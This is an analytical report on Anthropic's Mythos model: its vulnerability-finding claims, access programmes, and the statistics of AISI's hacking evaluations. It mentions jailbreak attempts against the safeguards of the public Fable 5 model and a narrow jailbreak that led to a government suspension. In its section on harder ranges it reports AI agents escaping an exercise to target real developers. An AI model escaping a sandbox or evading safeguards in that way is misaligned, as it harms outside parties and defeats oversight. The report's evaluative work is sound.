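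- On 7 April itself, Amazon's cloud business published AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), about a flaw in Firecracker, its software for running virtual machines. It closely resembles the cloud flaw that Carlini and colleagues described without naming the product.
- FreeBSD's developers released two fixes in April and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". A contributor to the FreeBSD forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* could not tell whether that meant Mythos or a public model. The fixes fit one of the hashed items.
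- A flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, let an attacker impersonate any website to software that relied on it. This sounds like the certificate flaw that Carlini and colleagues said had become public that morning, although a similar flaw in another library, wolfSSL, is also a candidate.

Most of these appear on a public dashboard that Anthropic set up later. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed just under a hundred public CVE records there, including two Linux flaws that may also be among the hashed items. None of the records is for a web browser or smartphone, though some of the most striking claims in April were about these. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so some of the browser and smartphone flaws may never appear on it.

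The dashboard has more than 7,000 hashes of its own, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check them. Readers can't use them to establish what Anthropic knew in April, because they come from newly formatted records and a longer version of the hash formula. They will not match the April hashes even when the flaw is the same.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026), for example, gives 28 March as the date of the commitment, but the file behind the hash has a creation time of 14 May, so that exact file cannot have existed in March. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that its commitment dates come from internal records and may be earlier than the hash. There is little reason to think the company invented the discovery, because Botan's developers released a fix on 6 April, and that fix is much better evidence than the hash.

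Anthropic was slow to add flaws to the dashboard at first. In June, Garrity found that it still listed the same 27 fixed flaws as at its launch almost three weeks earlier, and that ten others had passed the company's 90-day limit for disclosure. The FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic's best example of a complete attack, was missing then but has since appeared.

### Thousands of flaws and 198 reviews

Anthropic claimed thousands of high-severity flaws more firmly in its announcement than in its technical post. It wrote in the announcement that Mythos had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain the flaws were that severe, and based their estimate on a sample. Security contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and rated each flaw critical, high, medium or low. They gave the same rating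 as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If this held for the remaining reports, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more rated high.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that such a large claim relied on only 198 reviews. The size of the sample is not really the problem. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

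1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.044

or about four percentage points either way. The true rate of agreement would then probably be between 85% and 93%. This is precise enough for the purpose, and it would be about as precise for fifty thousand reports as for five thousand.

The sample wasn't random. Anthropic sent the most severe reports for human review first, to get those flaws fixed soonest, so the 198 reviewed reports are a poor guide to those still waiting. The formula also assumes that the reports are independent of one another. If many came from the same few projects, a contractor who agreed with the model's rating on one would be likely to agree on the next, and the real margin would be wider. And if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, they may have been inclined to go along with it.

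Carlini and colleagues also gave only an overall rate of agreement, not one for each level of severity. The dashboard has since provided rates by severity, based on a much larger set of reviews. Anthropic's figures below are for 2 November and include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos.

| Claude's rating | Flaws reviewed | Outside firm gave the same rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
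| Critical | 302 | 170 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 27 | 79% |
| All | 1,868 | 1,643 | 88% |

The overall rate is almost the same as in April, but when Claude rated a flaw critical, the outside firms agreed only a little more than half the time. Anthropic says this is because the firms consider how each project judges severity, which the model cannot do when it first writes its report.

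The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of reports. A sample with equal numbers of critical and high ratings would give an agreement rate of about 76%, even if the model's judgement did not change. The estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws is also weaker, because at the November rate about 560 of every thousand flaws the model called critical would keep that rating.

The broader claim is much better supported. When the firms disagreed with a critical rating, they usually lowered it only one step, to high. Claude rated 1,430 of the reviewed flaws high or critical, and the firms put 1,373 of them, or 96%, in one of those two levels. Anthropic's April estimate of "thousands of serious flaws" was therefore reasonable, though "more than a thousand critical ones" was probably too high. The reviewed flaws are still not a random sample, and this table leaves out reports that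 never reached the public ledger.

When many copies of a model search the same software, two reports may describe the same flaw. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates. Garrity also found several flaws for which the developers seem to have released a fix before they received Anthropic's report. Garrity mentions one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

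## Why Anthropic withheld Mythos, and who could use it

Anthropic's decision covered only the Preview version of Mythos, and it meant to release similar models once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests. In April it wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but that it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". It planned to try the safeguards first on a new Opus model, which could do less damage if they failed.

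Although Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, many of its partners had been working with the model for several weeks before the public announcement, and Anthropic intended to charge for it.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic's reasoning starts from the fact that attackers and defenders need the same skill. A model that finds a flaw in a browser can help developers fix it or help criminals exploit it. Even a working exploit can help defenders, because it shows busy developers that the flaw is serious. Anthropic also believes Mythos is good at hacking because it is good at programming. If so, the company could not easily remove the model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming.

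It could instead leave the ability in place and refuse dangerous requests, but this is difficult when honest and dishonest users ask for the same things. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Such safeguards would also have to be precise, because a filter that blocked every question about vulnerabilities would block the people trying to fix them.

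Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models, and feared that some would release them without precautions. In April it said only that such models would not take long to arrive, but by June it predicted that many other developers would have them within 6 to 12 months. Holding Mythos back could not prevent that, but it could give selected defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls a "head start".

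The value of the head start depends on how defenders use it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis for national security readers, agrees that restricting the model "only buys time" and notes that organisations often take weeks or months to install a fix after its release. Anthropic similarly wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and fixing flaws. A fix can also lead attackers to the flaw, so each one that a Glasswing partner releases temporarily leaves companies that are slow to update more exposed. An ordinary British firm could benefit from the programme mainly by installing updates quickly. Cyber Essentials, which the ministers recommended in their letter, already requires this.

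Fast updates do not help everyone, though. Just Security also discusses schools, hospitals and utilities that run old systems with no available fixes and cannot afford to replace them. Many may move to services run by the few large companies that had early access to Mythos. That could well make them safer, but a failure at one of those companies would then affect far more people.

### What Glasswing's members received

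Anthropic started Glasswing with eleven partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, an open-source body. None of the eleven is British. Anthropic also let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software use Mythos to scan their own code and open-source projects, but did not name them in the announcement.

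Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in credits to run the model. The full amount would pay for about 5,000 searches like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often only part of a word. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

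Anthropic expected members to look for flaws in their own systems and to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to find weak points. It committed to reporting publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run such work in the medium term.

AISI had early access to Mythos for testing, not for defensive work. Its tests informed the British government about the model early but did not fix any British software.

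### British banks wait for access

AISI is the only British organisation well documented as having access to Mythos by 15 April, the date of the ministers' letter. The next day Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said in a television interview that British financial institutions would have Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

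That did not happen. On 20 April JPMorgan was still the only bank with confirmed access, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026), and the head of Deutsche Bank said everyone was trying to get it. On 29 May British banks had still not been able to check their systems with the model, according to Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but Bailey thought the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

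Other accounts support Bailey. The law firm CMS wrote that Anthropic had limited access to around 40 organisations, most of them American, after the White House asked it not to distribute Mythos more widely. Just Security described reports that the administration opposed a plan to add another 70 members to Glasswing. Anthropic had restricted the model on safety grounds, but by May the American government seems to have been the bigger obstacle to British banks getting access.

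As a partial substitute, Anthropic agreed at Governor Bailey's request to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS. The board brings together financial authorities from many countries.

In July Reuters reported that only a few banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the UK arms of American lenders. Most of the companies that ministers warned in April could not use the model, and most of the country's banks went several months without it. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the Treasury's "AI champion" for banking, told Reuters that Britain should build AI models and infrastructure so that it did not rely entirely on American technology.

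### The marketing charge

Some critics thought Anthropic was withholding Mythos to advertise it. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) mentions accusations that the company was overhyping a technology that is its "stock in trade" while competing with OpenAI. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product too powerful for the public is also praising it, and the banks' scramble for Mythos shows that limiting access did not reduce demand.

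Anthropic's decision reminded many people of OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that could write convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Some AI researchers approved, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, and the full model in November. The harms it feared did not appear. Jack Clark, who handled the policy side of that decision at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic.

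The evidence was much better in 2026. OpenAI had been guessing what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to old flaws in widely used software that the developers had since fixed. The Decoder also cites Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had until recently been obviously wrong or poor, and that this had suddenly changed. It also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl and was spending hours a day on such reports. But most of these reports presumably came from models already on sale, so they are better evidence that AI in general had become good at finding flaws than that Anthropic needed to withhold Mythos.

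In 2019 the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that OpenAI's delay was much use, because others could easily replicate GPT-2. The same objection could be raised to withholding Mythos, given Anthropic's own forecast. However, a short delay was more useful in 2026, because developers can fix many flaws in nine months, which was too little time to make the public immune to fake news.

The programmer and commentator Simon Willison accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. This seems the most sensible view. Withholding Mythos probably helped Anthropic's business, but that has little bearing on whether the model could do what the company said.

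### Unauthorised users

On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission. According to AFP, the group used several methods, including access that one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company confirmed it was looking into a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had found no sign that the breach went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

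Anthropic uses such vendors to help develop its models. The group therefore seems to have got in by a route unrelated to Glasswing, so choosing the programme's members more carefully would not have stopped them. Any restriction of this kind depends on everyone with a login, including contractors' staff. ICAEW, the accountants' body, mentioned the rumours when it reported doubts about whether companies like Anthropic and OpenAI could keep these models out of the wrong hands.

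Neither AFP nor CBS News reported that the group had attacked anyone, and using a model through somebody else's account is less serious than stealing a copy, because the developer can close the account. But news of a leak emerged after only two weeks, and Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos on the assumption that this would give months of protection. The ministers' letter did not mention the restriction, and even a business that knew about it would have been unwise to rely on it.

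### A public version in June

In late May Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would give all customers access to models with similar cyber abilities within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Before that, it expanded Glasswing, announcing on 2 June about 150 new members from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, for a total of around 200. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

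A week later Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed requests on risky subjects to the less capable Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members and had some of those safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

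Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position less than three months earlier, when it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public still did not get what Anthropic had withheld in April, because Fable 5 was supposed to pass requests for help with hacking to a weaker model. The release is therefore weak evidence that the danger had been small. Anthropic had also accepted safeguards that were strong but not very precise, and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, though on average they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

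Before the launch, AISI and others tried to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A method of doing this is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. SecurityWeek reported that outside hackers were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak but found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few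 minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way.

This report can't present the government's case as fully, because its letter to Anthropic gave no details. But the example illustrates the problem with safeguards that Anthropic had described ten days earlier. An honest developer would ask a model to fix the flaws in some code, and the answer to that request would also show an attacker where the flaws are.

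*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview throughout, while ENISA lost its access. In late June the US government allowed about 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, a result that Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. British companies had learned that the US government could cut off their access to an American model in an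 evening, whatever they were using it for.

### Access by application

In August, Anthropic began letting business customers on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their code, without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the scans run through a product called Claude Security, which gives the customer a list of flaws and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each fix. Customers cannot give the model their own instructions, so they cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software.

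Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not let AISI test the model before release, though it gave it to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In April, ministers had relied on this kind of access for the only test result in their letter.

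On 6 October Anthropic let security professionals in general apply to use Mythos. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program, under which safeguards had interrupted vetted users of Opus and Sonnet less often. The help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
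| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids, with the riskiest techniques |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The tiers roughly separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. Someone with Defense Access can use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real, but needs Red Team Access to develop attacks with the model. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It normally requires users to let it keep their data to check for misuse. The higher tiers have stricter security conditions, such as background checks on staff.

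Individuals have to prove their identity with an official photo document and describe their security work. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid Claude subscription could therefore apply to use a more capable model than the one Anthropic had reserved for about fifty organisations in April. The researcher could not apply for permission to develop exploits with the more capable model.

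British security firms can apply too. Anthropic accepts CHECK, the NCSC's accreditation for penetration testers, as evidence for Red Team Access. The top tier, which covers the most sensitive work, is harder to enter because Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October, says that existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without applying again. It also says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed in June that schemes like this let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

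Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is again the same model as its public counterpart. Organisations can apply for it through the cyber programme or a parallel one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, with exceptions for some customers. Enterprise customers outside the programmes can still use the model indirectly through Claude Security.

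Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, still passes many questions about hacking to Opus 4.8. But in early tests its safeguards blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's did, and Anthropic says they are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI returned as one of the outside organisations that tested the model before its release.

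## What the government's controlled tests measured

AISI tested Mythos on short hacking puzzles and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. These tests were the only evidence about Mythos that the ministers cited in their letter. On the easier puzzles the model did about as well as its best rivals, but it got further into one of the simulated networks than any earlier model had.

### The puzzles

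In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a model attacks a small practice system and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text called the flag. The flag might be in a file that only a website's administrator can open, so the model would have to find a flaw in the login page, use it to log in as the administrator and read the file. A computer can check the flag, so nobody has to judge how good the attack was. AISI's tasks involve skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

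AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them. The table combines AISI's April results with the definitions and task counts from its July post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The counts cover a subset of 70 of the 96 tasks. Success rates for the three easier levels are approximate because they come from The Decoder's reading of AISI's charts, in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

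| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks in the subset | Token limit per attempt | Mythos's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security work | 18 | 2.5 million | About 95% |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 | 2.5 million | About 85% |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | 50 million | About 93% |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 50 million | 73% |

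Mythos did better on the practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice ones, probably because AISI let it use twenty times as many tokens on them. The token limit covers everything the model reads and writes during an attempt, so a higher limit gives it longer to try things and recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. The models were told whether they had solved a task, but not whether they were getting closer. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised the 73% as well.

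On the two easiest levels, Mythos performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The expert tasks are more informative, since no model could complete any of them before April 2025, but there seem to be few of them. AISI gave Mythos five attempts at each task, so if it used the eight expert tasks in the July subset, a 73% success rate would mean about 29 successes in 40 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

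The real margin is probably wider, because a model that knows how to solve a puzzle will tend to solve it every time. In the extreme case, where Mythos either always solved a task or always failed it, AISI would effectively have had only eight trials, and the margin would be about 31 points. The 73% figure is good evidence that Mythos could solve many expert puzzles, but a different set might have given a noticeably different result.

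### The simulated company network

A real attack on a company involves many puzzles in a row, which the attacker must first identify. The attacker might find a password on one computer, use it to log in to another, and find a flaw there that gives access to a third. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test this kind of attack. It has about 20 machines in four sections, with weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

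AISI ran Mythos, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It gave several older models only five attempts at that limit. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's July post. That is far less than 20 hours of a security expert's time would cost.

Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and expected it to do better with a higher limit.

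### How much ten attempts can show

AISI did not publish a margin of error for the three completions, but it is easy to calculate one. If *p* is the true rate at which Mythos would finish the exercise, and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. With a true rate of 6.7%, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. With a true rate of 65.2%, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The usual 95% range therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. Mythos might finish the exercise once in fifteen attempts, or twice in three.

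Even at 7%, the low end, an attacker who could make ten undetected attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

The completions alone are fairly weak evidence that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6. Opus finished none of its ten attempts, but its true completion rate could still be as high as 31%. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's about one time in ten (120 ÷ 1,140). GPT-5.4 also finished none of its ten attempts, and including it reduces the chance to about 3% (120 ÷ 4,060).

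The average number of steps distinguishes an attempt that stalls at step 2 from one that stalls at step 31, while a count of completions treats both as failures. The average also depends less on luck in a single attempt. If one more of Mythos's attempts had completed all 32 steps instead of 18, its completion rate would have risen from 30% to 40%, but its average would have risen by only 1.4 steps.

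However, much of the six-step gap between the two models' averages comes from the three attempts that Mythos completed. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos, since it sets the model's seven worst attempts against all ten of Opus's.

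The average also has a margin of error. Even if those seven attempts had all reached the same step, the 95% range would be about 17 to 27 steps. Relative to the scale, that is about half as wide as the range for the completion rate, but still wide. The steps also vary in difficulty, so completing 22 steps does not make Mythos 38% better at hacking than a model that completes 16. Mythos was probably better than Opus 4.6 at this exercise, but ten attempts each are too few to show by how much.

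### The failure on Cooling Tower

AISI also ran Mythos on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos did not complete it in April.

AISI warned that the failure did not show that power stations and factories were safe from Mythos, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and never had a proper chance to attack the industrial equipment. The failure is more useful as evidence about office networks. Mythos could sometimes take over the whole of The Last Ones, but it could not get through the IT part of this other simulated network. Its success therefore depended on the particular network, and AISI had only two to test it on.

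### No defenders and no alarms

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own, once it had access to the network.

Mythos already had access at the start of every attempt, so the exercise measured how much damage an intruder with Mythos could do, not how easily one could break in.

The simulated network also had no active defenders. It lacked the security software that many companies use, and Mythos was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. This probably made a large difference, because a model can try thousands of passwords or scan every machine if nobody is watching, while in a well-run company the same behaviour might get it cut off within minutes. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues for similar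 reasons that tests of AI hacking need active defenders, and says they should go beyond capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs).

These limits are less reassuring for a company that has no one watching its network. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. If they are right, many small British firms may be more like The Last Ones than like a well-defended network. But AISI built The Last Ones with a complete route to control of the network, and a small firm with weak passwords and old software may not have flaws that form such a route.

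### Was Mythos "substantially more capable"?

The results from The Last Ones support the ministers' claim that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. Mythos was the first model to finish the test, and it completed six more steps on average than the next best model.

The other results add little support for the ministers' word "substantially". Mythos was about level with its rivals on the easier puzzles, and AISI described the CTF results overall as "continued improvement". Mythos's failure on Cooling Tower is consistent with the ministers' claim, because no other model had completed that range, but does not support it. The claim therefore relies mainly on ten attempts at one simulated network, The Last Ones. Ofcom's milder word a week later, "incrementally", reasonably describes the puzzle results but understates the result on The Last Ones.

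"Cyber offence" is also rather broad for what AISI measured. A 32-step attack requires both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan without losing track or repeating itself. In July AISI noted that results on its ranges do not show which of these a model lacks when it stalls. Some of Mythos's advantage may have been persistence rather than better hacking. If so, general improvements in handling long tasks should make models more dangerous hackers even if developers never train them to hack, which matters more for forecasts than for a company under attack.

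AISI's exercises contained weaknesses for Mythos to find, so they did not measure how well it finds unknown flaws in real software. Most of the code in a browser or operating system contains nothing useful to an attacker, and the model has to decide when to give up on a file. It may also produce plausible but false reports of flaws, which people must spend time checking. A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise does not penalize these mistakes, since the model can keep trying until it finds the flag.

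Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tests this skill more directly with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some require the model to discover a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts at the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the hardest category. The ministers had no comparable figure for Mythos in April.

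### A newer version of Mythos

In May the AI Security Institute said it had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos and found it better at hacking than the one it had described in April. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and developers often produce several during training.

AISI's April results were for an early internal version of Mythos. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that Project Glasswing's members received a stronger version on 7 April. The ministers' letter relied on tests of a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using, so its evidence understated what Mythos could do.

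The results for the two ranges are below, with the same kind of 95% range as before.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | 95% range | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | None |
| Mythos, results from April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | None |
| Mythos, results from May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | None |

The newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the older version in three of ten, but the margins of error overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would have six or more of those successes almost one time in five. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely. AISI did not publish an average number of steps for Mythos on Cooling Tower, so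 it is hard to know how far the failed attempts got.

A larger token budget might not have helped the newer version much on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that its average progress levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of all 32 steps. They counted a model as having levelled off if its score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The plateau suggests that the unsuccessful attempts had mostly got stuck rather than run out of tokens. In April AISI had expected more tokens to keep helping the older version.

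GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the version of Mythos behind the ministers' warning. That result is far better evidence that the threat went beyond one company than the growth of OpenAI's access scheme is. The newer Mythos finished more often than GPT-5.5, six times to three, but that difference could easily be luck.

By then the puzzles had become too easy to show which of the leading models was better. AISI estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, and the doubling rate in the letter is based on these estimates. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. In the May results, Mythos solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. These results can't show how either model would do on a puzzle that would take a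 human a week.

### A harder network

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with proper defences. In July 2026, open internet access allowed AI agents, most of them running Mythos 5, to go outside a hacking exercise and target real software developers. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI has not reported a result for Mythos on this network, but said it expected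 to test other companies' models.

Zero Energy removes some of the doubts about the April tests, at least for newer models. It had security software that reacted automatically to threats, and the models had to work out their own route. But there was no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond over those 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' important protections because it did not work properly in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the company, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

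The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But according to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, whereas the ministers' letter had set no such deadline.

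## What use on real software and comparison with other models showed

Kendall and Jarvis warned businesses about AI models that could find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits. It was also very good at finding flaws, but so were some models already on sale. Nobody has properly measured how far ahead of them Mythos was at finding flaws. Nearly all the evidence came out after the ministers' letter.

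### A combined score for hacking

In June Epoch AI collected results from about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure whether a model can build exploits, and merged them into a single index. A simple average would not work, because each model has taken only some of the tests, and 20% on a hard test can be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. An index of this kind typically gives each model an ability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and assumes that the model's expected score is

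1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

Epoch also adjusted for tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym, for example, is a set of 898 known flaws, and its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them could let an attacker run code of their choosing. Epoch therefore treated a score of 65% as full marks.

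On this index, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had continued, a model this good would have been due around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the gap between the models.

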